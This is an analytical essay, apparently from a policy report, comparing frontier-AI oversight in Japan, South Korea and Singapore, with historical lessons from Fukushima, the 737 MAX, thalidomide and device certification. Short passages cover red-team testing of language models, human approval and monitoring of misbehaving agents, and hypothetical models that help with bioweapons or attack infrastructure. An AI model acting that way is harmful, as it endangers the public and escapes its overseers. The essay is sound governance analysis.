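Even these fines are on hold until at least January 2027. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement. IAPP quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The US International Trade Administration says that the ministry will generally put off investigations too, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*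 says that the ministry can still investigate and suspend a dangerous service. Both accounts can be true if the ministry has these powers but generally chooses not to use them until serious harm has occurred, which is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

In January a government official defended the law as a foundation for further discussion, not a perfect product, according to CoinGeek. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. The most important for catastrophic risk, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Both were still bills in August. Others would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple photo edits from labelling.

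### Singapore: tests that companies run themselves

Singapore had no general AI statute when it issued its latest major framework in January 2026. Its best-known tool is AI Verify, testing software that the government launched in 2022. A company runs the software on its own system, answers questions about how it manages the system, and gets a report it can show to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models with question sets and simulated attacks.

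These tools make testing cheaper, which helps a bank or hospital that wants to check a chatbot before using it. They do much less to restrain a frontier developer, which already has better tests and can choose not to disclose bad results.

The January framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a company database. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment and to require human approval for important or irreversible actions. It also covers monitoring and what users need to know. This advice is sensible for businesses that deploy agents and reduces the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but it does not tell developers when a model is too dangerous to release.

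Singapore's safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, researches testing methods and takes part in joint tests with other national institutes. The country may contribute more by bringing rivals together. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The *Consensus* argues that competitors share an interest in some of this research, because a better method for detecting a dangerous capability helps everyone without revealing how to build the model. It does not bind any government or company, which is probably why so many participants could agree on it.

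### The case for countries that import their models

A country that imports its AI models has little bargaining power with their developers. Japan has fewer than 125 million people, South Korea about 52 million and Singapore about 6 million, all far fewer than the EU. If Singapore imposed costly duties, a developer could leave without losing much revenue, and Singaporean companies would lose access to tools for defending their networks. Even without such duties, an importing country would benefit from many of the safeguards that developers adopt to satisfy regulators in the EU or California.

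A country with strict rules could also lose its expertise. Companies like SK Telecom employ people who know how to train large models, and governments need such people to judge foreign models. If local development stopped, officials would depend even more on what American and Chinese companies told them.

Finally, guidance is quick to change. Japan's working group first met on 28 October 2026, and an outline bill was ready 30 days later. But quick revision is useful only if officials revise the right things. Version 1.2 of Japan's business guidelines mostly clarified terms, according to Hamamoto (2026, *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines*). Japan's government began writing a law when it decided that it needed companies to answer its questions.

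This argument is persuasive for imported models that stronger regulators already supervise, but weaker for a model that a local company trains and offers only at home, because foreign regulators might never examine it.

### A local company that refuses

Suppose a local developer plans to publish the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The national safety institute finds that the model gives amateurs reliable help with a biological weapon and asks the developer to wait. The developer disputes the finding and refuses.

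In Japan, officials could advise the company again, warn the public, and put pressure on its investors and public customers. A company that depends on government computing subsidies might well give in, as Sumitomo did, but a well-funded start-up with mostly foreign customers might not. The proposed amendment would let the government issue an order, but it is written for services that people in Japan already use. The Diet would need to make clear that an order can also cover a model that hasn't been released, because the weights can't be recalled after launch.

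South Korea's ministry has formal powers, but the safety duties start at twenty times this model's size. Unless the model counted as high-impact for another reason, the ministry might have no violation to correct. Kim's bill would help by letting the state designate the model because of its danger.

Singapore would have to rely on persuasion, at least at first. Its Cybersecurity Act lets a minister order emergency measures against a serious and imminent cyber threat. That power might cover a model that was about to attack a power station, but it would be hard to apply to instructions for a pathogen. Few local companies would want to defy the government, because the country is small and the state is a major investor and customer, but a company that could relocate would have less to fear.

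### How the three compare

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sight of models | By request | Reports on the largest models | By request |
| Independent checks | Institute, if the developer agrees | Ministry and institute | Institute, if the developer agrees |
| Power to stop | None specific; orders proposed | Suspension orders | Emergency cyber powers |
| Penalty for carelessness | None; penalties for defiance proposed | Up to 30 million won after an order, deferred | None specific to AI |
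| Near-miss reports | No duty; proposal centres on serious harm | Only for the largest models | No duty specific to AI |
| Reach abroad | Proposal covers foreign services | Local representatives | Hosts international cooperation |

South Korea has the strongest legal powers of the three countries, but they are almost unused because of its threshold and grace period. Japan's powers could become stronger than South Korea's if the Diet passes a strong version of the amendment, particularly one that applies to models before release.

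All three countries are weak on the remaining criterion, resistance to capture and political change. Officials can weaken guidance as quickly as they can revise it, often without a vote in parliament. Guidance works best when officials and companies talk often and trust each other, but officials in such close relationships may stop asking awkward questions, as Japan's nuclear regulator did before the Fukushima accident. The Korean government renamed the Act's central oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which IAPP reads as a shift from oversight to economic growth. An independent safety institute that published its findings would make such a shift harder to hide, but it would first need the right to see the models.

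## Do lasting national habits of regulation explain the differences?

Long before anyone trained a large AI model, Japanese ministries steered companies with requests, and American companies fought their regulators in court. Many scholars think such habits last and that each country has a regulatory style, a settled way of making and enforcing rules that appears in one industry after another. If they are right, Britain's testing institute and California's lawsuit against OpenAI reflect how each place regulates in general more than anything specific to AI. A government that copied another country's AI law might also get quite different results.

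### Five accounts of regulatory style

David Vogel compared British and American pollution control in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). According to Kagan's 1988 review, *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue*, Vogel found that American laws were long and precise, with fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 a day. American agencies had to publish draft rules, answer objections and often defend the result in court. British laws were short and broad. The Alkali Inspectorate, Britain's main air pollution agency, worked out "presumptive limits" in private talks with companies, and British regulators almost never prosecuted. Vogel attributed the difference to Britain's respected civil service, companies willing to cooperate with it, and a public that did not particularly mistrust big business.

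Robert Kagan calls the American pattern adversarial legalism. *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), which he edited with Lee Axelrad, describes it as making policy and settling disputes through formal legal contests dominated by the parties' lawyers. Kagan traces it to two conflicting American attitudes. Since the 1960s Americans have demanded protection from pollution, discrimination and dangerous products, which takes a strong government, but they also mistrust strong government. Congress therefore gave regulators new powers, divided those powers among many agencies, and let both companies and campaigners challenge the agencies in court.

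Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemologies" for the ways a particular public expects the state to produce, test and use expert knowledge (*Civic Epistemologies*). *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) compared how Britain, Germany and the United States regulated biotechnology and found systematic differences. Broadly, she argues that Americans trust numbers and open contests between experts, the British trust experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans trust expert bodies that represent the relevant interests.

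Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) is about technology companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, she summarizes the American model as largely market-driven, the Chinese one as state-driven and the European one as rights-driven.

Angela Huyue Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2022) attributes Chinese policy's swings between leniency and crackdown to a hierarchy in which a few leaders hold the power but chronically lack information. While those leaders favour an industry, regulators leave it largely alone. When the leaders change their minds, regulators act hard and fast. In 2021, for example, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

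### Checking the theories against 2026

If Vogel and Kagan are right, American AI rules should be detailed, public and often fought over in court. The states fit this pattern fairly well, especially California with its suit against OpenAI, but the federal government does not. The White House kept its testing framework private and met selected companies to clear up the confusion, which is closer to Vogel's account of Britain's Alkali Inspectorate than to his account of American agencies.

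Bradford's "market-driven" label fits an administration that dislikes regulation, but it does not fit the June order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. The order could be explained as a national security exception, which even free-market governments make. But catastrophic risk falls largely within that exception, so the label is least useful for explaining how governments handle catastrophic risk, which is central to this comparison.

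Britain fitted Vogel's account well until recently, because AISI tests models by agreement and imposes no penalties. In October 2026 ministers proposed compulsory inspections backed by sanctions. Vogel's account could still cover this proposal, since the clause is broad and leaves the details to officials, but it would then fit both voluntary testing and compulsory inspection, and so would rule out little.

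The EU's Digital Omnibus is modest evidence against Bradford's view that rights drive European regulation. If she were right, one would expect the EU to protect its rules on hiring, credit and policing first. Instead, it postponed those rules and left the safety duties for frontier models on schedule. The evidence is only modest because the EU delayed the rules without repealing them.

Kelemen and Bignami (2017) review their disagreement over whether Europe is becoming more like America. Daniel Kelemen thinks a style close to adversarial legalism is spreading across the EU. Francesca Bignami, who studied data privacy, sees tougher enforcement by officials combined with self-regulation by industry. Bignami's description suits the AI Act better, because developers choose much of the content of their own safety frameworks while the Commission can fine them.

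China's filing system is clearly state-driven, but Zhang's cycle is harder to check. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, the questioner cites her view that regulators have regulated AI lightly to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. Officials did soften the generative AI rules in 2023, and enforcement rose in 2026. That rise could be the start of a crackdown or ordinary policing, and the theory does not predict how long each phase should last.

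Zhang's account is still the most worrying of the five for catastrophic risk, because if leaders hear bad news late, the lenient phase could last until after an accident.

Jasanoff's theory fits these cases better than one might expect of work on biotechnology. AISI's directors wrote a letter admitting high uncertainty, and the prime minister published it and acted on it the next day, as one would expect in a country that trusts experienced public servants. The White House chose a numerical test but classified it, so outside experts cannot contest the result. Jasanoff (2022) argues in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America* that expert practices have to match a society's own expectations before people broadly accept them. American officials may therefore find it hard to persuade the public with a secret score, and people abroad may trust a British test result less than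 people in Britain do.

### The same company under different regulators

Whether style affects safety is a separate question, and the ideal test would be to watch the same company do the same work under different regulators. Kagan and Axelrad came close in a project that began at Berkeley in 1995. Nine of its ten case studies each examined one multinational company, and the tenth covered several chemical companies. Every case compared the United States with at least one other rich democracy. The researchers interviewed managers and lawyers, and often also read the companies' permits and correspondence with regulators.

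Three of the cases give a sense of the results:

| What the company needed | Time in the United States | Time elsewhere | Extra protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of plans to investigate and clean up polluted factory sites | 15 and 11 years | Britain, about 1 year; Netherlands, just over 5 | None, according to the company |
| Permits for a landfill | California, 11 years; Pennsylvania, about 5 | Britain, 8 years; Netherlands, about 5 | Thicker lining |
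| Air pollution permits for car paint shops | Over 4 years at both plants | Germany, 5 and 17 months | Slightly tighter limits |

The American process was usually slower and more expensive. The landfill company spent $15 million on legal services in California and about $137,000 in England. In most of the ten cases, the companies did not protect the public noticeably better in the United States. Legal procedure most clearly made things worse at the polluted factory sites, where the British and Dutch clean-ups were well under way while the American ones still awaited approval.

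The researchers acknowledged that this evidence has limits. They found companies through personal contacts, and managers sometimes suggested which area of regulation to study and may have picked the areas where American rules annoyed them most. Other differences between plants complicate the comparison. A maker of metal parts handled its waste at least as carefully in Japan, where it had never paid a fine, as in the United States, where it had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in fines. But its Japanese plant was very profitable and its American ones barely made money, so the Japanese managers could more easily afford to be careful.

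Large companies may also respond better to a cooperative regulator than small ones. Kagan and Axelrad cite research by Richard Wokutch on Japanese carmakers, whose plants in Japan had better safety records than their plants in America, although Japanese inspectors imposed far fewer penalties. But among small parts suppliers, the American firms were safer. Frontier developers are large but not equally careful, so a cooperative regulator might do well with some and badly with others.

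The book's exceptions may matter more for AI than its general finding. American companies seldom went to court when a single federal office had both the expertise and the power to hold up their products. This was true of genetically engineered medicines, new chemicals and railway tank cars. The tank-car regulator could take equipment out of service at once, and the company wanted above all to keep its trains running. Anthropic behaved in much the same way in June, when it disputed the government's reasons but switched off its models.

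This suggests that American litigiousness depends partly on how Congress designs an agency. It also varies between industries, as Parrillo (2025) makes plain in the title *Why Do Some U.S. Industries Sue Their Regulator Routinely While Others Hardly Ever Do?* National habits persist, though, and the American office that reviewed new chemicals was still much readier to impose fines than its European and Japanese counterparts.

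### How strict the rules are on paper

Ten cases cannot show which country is stricter overall, and famous cases can mislead, so Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They collected almost 12,000 mentions of risks from published lists, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Two researchers then judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rule on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the answer was unclear.

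The average score, weighted by the researchers' confidence in the scores, was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Over the whole period, the balance of strictness shifted towards Europe on 21 risks and towards the United States on 14.

The method is much better than picking examples, but it is crude. The two researchers' scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than twice the gap they were trying to measure. They also scored what the rules said, not whether anyone obeyed them. For catastrophic risk, the most serious limitation is that the method weighted every risk equally. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that the average would not show whether one side had been stricter about the gravest dangers and the other about minor ones.

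*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Environmental Risk Regulation*, by Jianhua Xu and Jonathan Wiener in The Regulatory Review, reports a similar result for China. In a random sample of 45 environmental risks, based on the rules as they stood in January 2017, the United States was stricter on 27 and China on 13, with five ties. The average gap was only 0.06 on a scale where zero meant equally strict. This study also covered only written rules, and the two countries may differ more in enforcement.

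Vogel later argued that a country's strictness can change over time. According to The Regulatory Review's *When It Comes to Regulation, Europe is the New United States*, he said in a talk that the United States regulated health and environmental risks far more strictly than Europe before 1990 and far less strictly afterwards. In the late 1970s, for instance, it banned non-essential uses of the chemicals thought to destroy the ozone layer, while most European governments waited for better evidence.

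The random sample only weakly supports this. But Vogel studied prominent risks, and AI is now a very prominent one, so his cases may be a better guide here. If he is right, a country's rules can go from stricter than Europe's to laxer even as it continues to rely on lawyers and courts in the same way.

### Who hosts the developers

A simpler explanation is that a country's regime depends on whether frontier developers are based there. If they are, strict rules could harm a domestic industry, but the government can make the companies comply. A country that imports its models risks less by being strict but has less power over the companies.

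Industrial interests explain some policies that national habits of regulation do not. The United States and China have very different habits of regulation, yet neither requires a licence for a training run or closely supervises how developers use their models internally. South Korea set its safety threshold far above the size of its own companies' models. The EU's heaviest duties fall mainly on American companies. Zhang's explanation of Chinese leniency towards AI, that it helps Chinese companies compete, is also more about industry than habit.

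California hosts several of the leading developers, but it has a binding frontier law and is suing one of them. This is an obvious problem for the theory that hosting developers makes governments more lenient, since California should then be among the most lenient governments in the world. The governor's veto of the stricter S.B. 1047 fits the theory better. Japan and the EU don't fit it well either, because both import most of their frontier models but chose very different laws. The size of the European market explains part of that difference.

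Neither explanation accounts well for when policy changed. US federal policy took three different positions from 2023 to 2026, while the country's courts, mistrust of government and leading developers stayed the same. An election explains one of those changes, and Anthropic's Mythos model explains much of another. In the eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the American, British and Japanese governments all moved towards more control, despite their different habits and industries.

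Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five possible explanations for transatlantic differences, including political systems, legal systems and trade protectionism. They found that none fully explained the pattern and concluded that the particular risk mattered more than broad national differences. Huq (2025) questions whether national ideas drive digital regulation in the way Bradford suggests. So few governments regulate frontier AI that nobody can yet separate these influences statistically.

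### Form and safety

A country's regulatory style is a reasonable guide to the form its regulation takes. Someone who had read Vogel and Kagan but knew nothing about AI could have guessed that an American state would sue a developer and that Britain would begin with expert advice, though they would have been wrong about the White House's approach.

Regulatory style is a much poorer guide to safety. Vogel found no clear evidence that either British or American pollution policy was more effective. Kagan describes a similar finding by John Braithwaite that American coal mines became safer after inspectors imposed 140,000 fines in 1980, but not noticeably more so than mines in Britain and France, where inspectors relied on persuasion. One study cited by Kagan and Axelrad does favour cooperation. In it, Lyle Scruggs found that the United States made less progress in cutting pollution between 1970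 and 1990 than Germany, Japan, Britain and other countries with less confrontational regulators.

The older studies are a weak guide to which style of regulation would work for frontier AI, so they don't show that any style will do. Smoke and mining deaths can be measured every year, so a British inspector could soon tell whether a friendly agreement was working. Officials dealing with catastrophic AI risk get no such regular results.

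Governments also have more choice in how they regulate than the word "style" implies, even within one country. Pennsylvania approved its landfill in less than half the time California took with the same company, largely because one state agency coordinated the permits. Congress could give CAISI that kind of authority over frontier models without first changing what Americans think of their government.

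## What nuclear power, aviation and medicines show

The AI regimes are too new to judge by their results. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have decades of results, and their regulators also had to decide how much testing and judgement to leave to companies.

| Case | What the company did | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear plants | Showed that it met detailed rules | State regulator |
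| British nuclear plants | Argued that its plant was safe | State regulator |
| Japanese nuclear plants before 2011 | Ran the plants and influenced the rules | An agency of the ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Designed the aircraft and approved much of the design | Boeing employees acting for the state, and the state itself |
| Thalidomide in West Germany | Tested and sold the drug | Nobody, in effect |
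| Thalidomide in the United States | Tested the drug and applied to sell it | State regulator |
| Medical devices in Europe | Tested the device | A private certifier that the company paid |
| Chinese medicines before 2007 | Tested the drug and applied to sell it | A state regulator whose leaders took bribes |

### Detailed rules and safety cases

The American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells operators in some detail what a safe reactor is. One rule requires the metal cladding around the fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if the reactor loses its coolant. The operator does the calculations to show that it would, and the NRC checks them.

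British licence conditions mostly set goals and let the operator decide how to meet them, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*. The basic legal duty, quoted in the regulator's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, is to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, an operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under that duty, the developer in the earlier example would have had to pay for the $2 billion precaution, because it would have cut society's expected loss by $5 billion a year.

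The operator makes a safety case, which the regulator's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. The operator identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each fault would be, and shows which equipment and staff would control it. It must also point out the weaknesses in its argument. It needs an adequate case before moving to the next stage, such as construction or operation, and must review the case at least every ten years.

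Safety cases suit new technology because nobody has to write detailed rules before the first plant exists. The EU's code of practice already includes a similar requirement for AI developers, who must explain in a Model Report why they consider the risks acceptable.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised the practice of writing safety cases to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to find out why it might not be. He also found that auditors tended to check the process and not the substance. Operators at the Nimrod's home base did not know its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer, gave full access to it.

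British nuclear operators have had a milder form of the same problem. In June 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation rewrote its guidance to help them return safety cases to their original purpose as practical tools, rather than "documents produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process" (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). American policy is meanwhile moving away from detailed rules. According to a comment filed with the NRC, Congress told the agency to make more room for performance-based methods, which set a required result and let the operator choose how to reach it.

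Accident records can't show which approach is safer. The United States had a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but it has run far more reactors than Britain. Serious accidents are so rare that even decades without one reveal little about how well a regulator works.

### Fukushima and the captured regulator

Japan offers better evidence, because investigators examined how a regulator had behaved. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. DW's *Japan's 'man-made' disaster* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's owner. The commission also found that the direct causes were foreseeable. According to Nuclear Engineering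 International, it described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator, NISA, as regulatory capture.

NISA belonged to METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power and later wrote Japan's account of agile governance. The commission reported that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with an agency outside METI.

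The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) cites an earlier inquiry's finding that operators defended themselves by saying they had met the government's standards, and that this damaged their own governance. A safety case makes that excuse harder to use, because the operator has to argue that the plant is safe, not merely that it complies.

The tsunami is an obvious confounder, a difference other than regulation that could explain the result. A regulator just as close to its industry might have avoided disaster in a country without large earthquakes. The inquiry therefore shows how capture can make a regulator ineffective, but not how often capture leads to disaster.

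### Boeing employees acting for the state

An American manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA delegates part of this work to some of the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked designs against federal rules while on the company's payroll.

The FAA at first kept 58 of the 93 parts of the 737 MAX certification plan and delegated the other 35 to Boeing, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the transportation secretary set up after two of the planes crashed. The FAA delegated more as it grew more confident in the design. By 2016 Boeing had 87% of the certification work, including the parts that covered the software later involved in both crashes, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification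 questions lack of FAA oversight*.

That software, MCAS, compensated for how the MAX's larger engines changed its handling. It could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

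The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes how the FAA missed the danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Four authorized representatives knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing staff decided, with an authorized representative's agreement, to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training.

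In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, more powerful. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Some Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and 39% of those who replied to a 2016 company survey said they perceived "undue pressure".

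Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general, a less partisan investigator, reached similar conclusions. It found that Boeing's representatives were not adequately independent and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is a reason to worry about relying on the American state AI laws, which mostly test whether a developer has followed its own procedure.

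The best defence of delegation is the safety record of American airlines. The Special Committee called the certification system effective and pointed out that the airline fatality rate had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The improvement is real, but comparing those two years exaggerates it. In 1996 two crashes, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. The 2019 figure leaves out everyone who died on the MAX, because they were flying with foreign airlines.

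Still, the FAA delegated work during decades when flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Boeing was also under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. Delegation seems to have failed because the people doing the checking answered to managers trying to save time and money, and the FAA knew too little to notice what was missing.

### Who grounded the MAX first

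China's regulator acted first, telling Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes its reasoning that both aircraft were new and had crashed during take-off. The European regulator followed on 12 March and Canada early on 13 March, according to FlightGlobal. Fortune (2019) reported that American officials repeated their support for the aircraft even after the European ban. The FAA grounded it later on 13 March, one day after saying it had no basis to do so. It cited new evidence from the wreckage, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

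China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because the two crashes looked alike, while the FAA waited for stronger evidence of a shared cause. China's decision was right, and a regulator facing a possible catastrophe should often act on that kind of evidence. But the order in which countries acted also matches their interests. Oman Observer's *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019) notes that China had historically followed the FAA and was in trade talks with Washington at the time. Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. Of the three regulators, the FAA oversaw the industry that would suffer most.

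The FAA had the power to ground the MAX. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency decided that new instructions to pilots would be enough while Boeing worked on a solution.

No foreign regulator had caught the flaw before the crashes either. They had relied largely on the FAA's certification when they approved the MAX, so the episode is useful for comparing how quickly regulators reacted but says little about the quality of their checks. Countries that plan to rely on another government's AI tests could miss the same flaws that government misses.

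In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The FAA had already taken over from Boeing the job of issuing final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. Even so, Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

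In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, about two months after Boeing delivered it (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). The fault lay in how Boeing built the aircraft, not in the design. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates again, and by June 2026 two of the OIG's 14 recommendations on certification were still open. Regulators seem to find it hard to do without delegation even after it has failed badly.

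### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is probably the strongest historical case for a release gate. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it without prescription in West Germany in 1957, as a sedative and morning sickness treatment. The country had no effective drug law, so the company judged the safety of its own product. The drug damaged some 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Advertisements called it completely safe until its ban in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

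American law required a company to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it. *Safety in treatment* reports that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to authorise thalidomide because she was concerned about the lack of safety data. Some American doctors gave patients trial samples, but the drug never went on general sale and the United States escaped most of the harm.

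This comparison is unusually clean because it involves the same drug in the same years, but luck still played a part. *Thalidomide-Revisited* says that the FDA withheld approval because of nerve damage in adults, not birth defects. Kelsey's questions delayed the drug long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover that it caused birth defects, which nobody at the FDA had predicted.

An AI release gate could help in the same way, since a delay over cyber risk might give researchers time to find a biological risk. But Americans learned that thalidomide caused birth defects from children harmed in other countries. If every country had waited for the same data on nerve damage, the birth defects might have emerged only after all of them had approved the drug. Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at about the same time, so a cautious country has less chance to learn from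 harm elsewhere.

Comparisons between countries that all check drugs before sale are much less informative. *How safe are new drugs?* finds that 4.2% of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and cites 2.9% for the United States. A low figure could mean that a regulator kept unsafe drugs off the market, or that it failed to notice unsafe drugs it had approved.

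### Private certifiers for medical devices

In the European Union, the maker of a heart valve or an artificial hip needs approval from a "notified body", typically a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays, while in the United States the FDA decides whether the device can be sold.

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that European certifiers approved between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for device type, approval route, company size and other factors, they found that devices approved first in Europe had their first alert or recall at about 2.9 times the rate of those approved first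 in the United States (the hazard ratio). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

The main difficulty with the study is that companies choose where to apply first. A company with a risky device and little evidence has good reason to start in Europe, where approval is easier. Of the 232 devices in the European group, 103 had no American approval. The FDA may have kept some dangerous ones off the American market, but some companies may never have applied to the agency.

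Recall rates can be a misleading measure of how well safety checks work. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, examined 28,556 devices and found that the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high for devices on the US FDA's stricter approval route as for those on the lighter one. The FDA uses the stricter route for the riskiest devices, so this difference does not show that strict checks make devices dangerous. Recalls also depend on people reporting problems, and *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation* cites an Australian estimate that only about 0.5% of adverse device events reach the authorities.

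The study by Hwang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that devices approved first in Europe had more problems, but only moderate evidence that private certification was the reason. The secrecy of the European system makes that explanation more plausible. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for information, including the clinical data behind the European approval, and only four supplied it. TÜV Rheinland, which certified the French company PIP, announced its inspections in advance, and PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years. Public evidence seems to matter for AI products too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 903 devices, found a higher hazard of recall among those with no public information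 on supporting clinical studies.

The best argument for European certifiers is that they were faster. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, European approval came a median of one month before American approval for devices on the lighter American route, and 36.3 months before it for devices that needed a completely new approval on the strict route. Patients who needed a good device of the second kind could have had it three years earlier. Yet Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors made little use of devices without trial results, and that sales picked up after the results came out. Some of the extra speed therefore brought little benefit, because doctors were waiting for the evidence that American approval required.

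### Bribery at China's drug regulator

A state regulator that controls access to a market can sell its approval. China's drug agency had approved 177,000 applications before 2007, many of them for minor changes to existing drugs, according to *A price and use comparison of generic versus originator cardiovascular medicines*. In 2007 Chinese courts sentenced the country's two top drug regulators to death for taking bribes. *Dangerous medicines* says that the sentences followed intense international pressure over counterfeit exports, and that corruption and a lack of protection for whistleblowers had undermined the country's stricter drug laws.

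The government tightened its approval rules that October, but checks on factories remained limited. In 2018 investigators found that the vaccine maker Changsheng had falsified production records, given inspectors false information and bribed officials, according to *Game-theoretic analysis of governance and corruption in China's pharmaceutical industry*. *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions* reports 234 on-site inspections of drug manufacturers that year, when China had about 7,000 manufacturers. If each inspection covered a different company, inspectors visited about 3% of them.

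The FDA is also a state regulator and has a much better record, so these scandals do not show that state approval is worse than private certification. China had thousands of small drug companies, weak courts and little independent press. It has only a few frontier AI developers, which the Cyberspace Administration could watch much more closely. But state approval of AI there would have a similar central weakness. If one agency's approval decides whether a company can do business, and no independent court or newspaper can examine its decisions, a corrupt or heavily pressured official can let a dangerous product through without anyone noticing.

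### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that a check loses its value when the product changes afterwards. Boeing, for example, strengthened MCAS without the relevant FAA officials knowing. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. Any regime that tests a model once before launch needs a rule about which later changes require another test.

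The checkers' independence also matters. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as European device makers do. Auditors would have less reason to be lenient if a regulator assigned them and paid them from a levy on the industry. Putting the safety agency in a ministry with a duty to promote the industry is also risky, as Japan found. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and AISI to the British department responsible for science and technology. Neither has behaved like NISA, but both would be safer if they were more independent of officials whose job is to help the industry grow.

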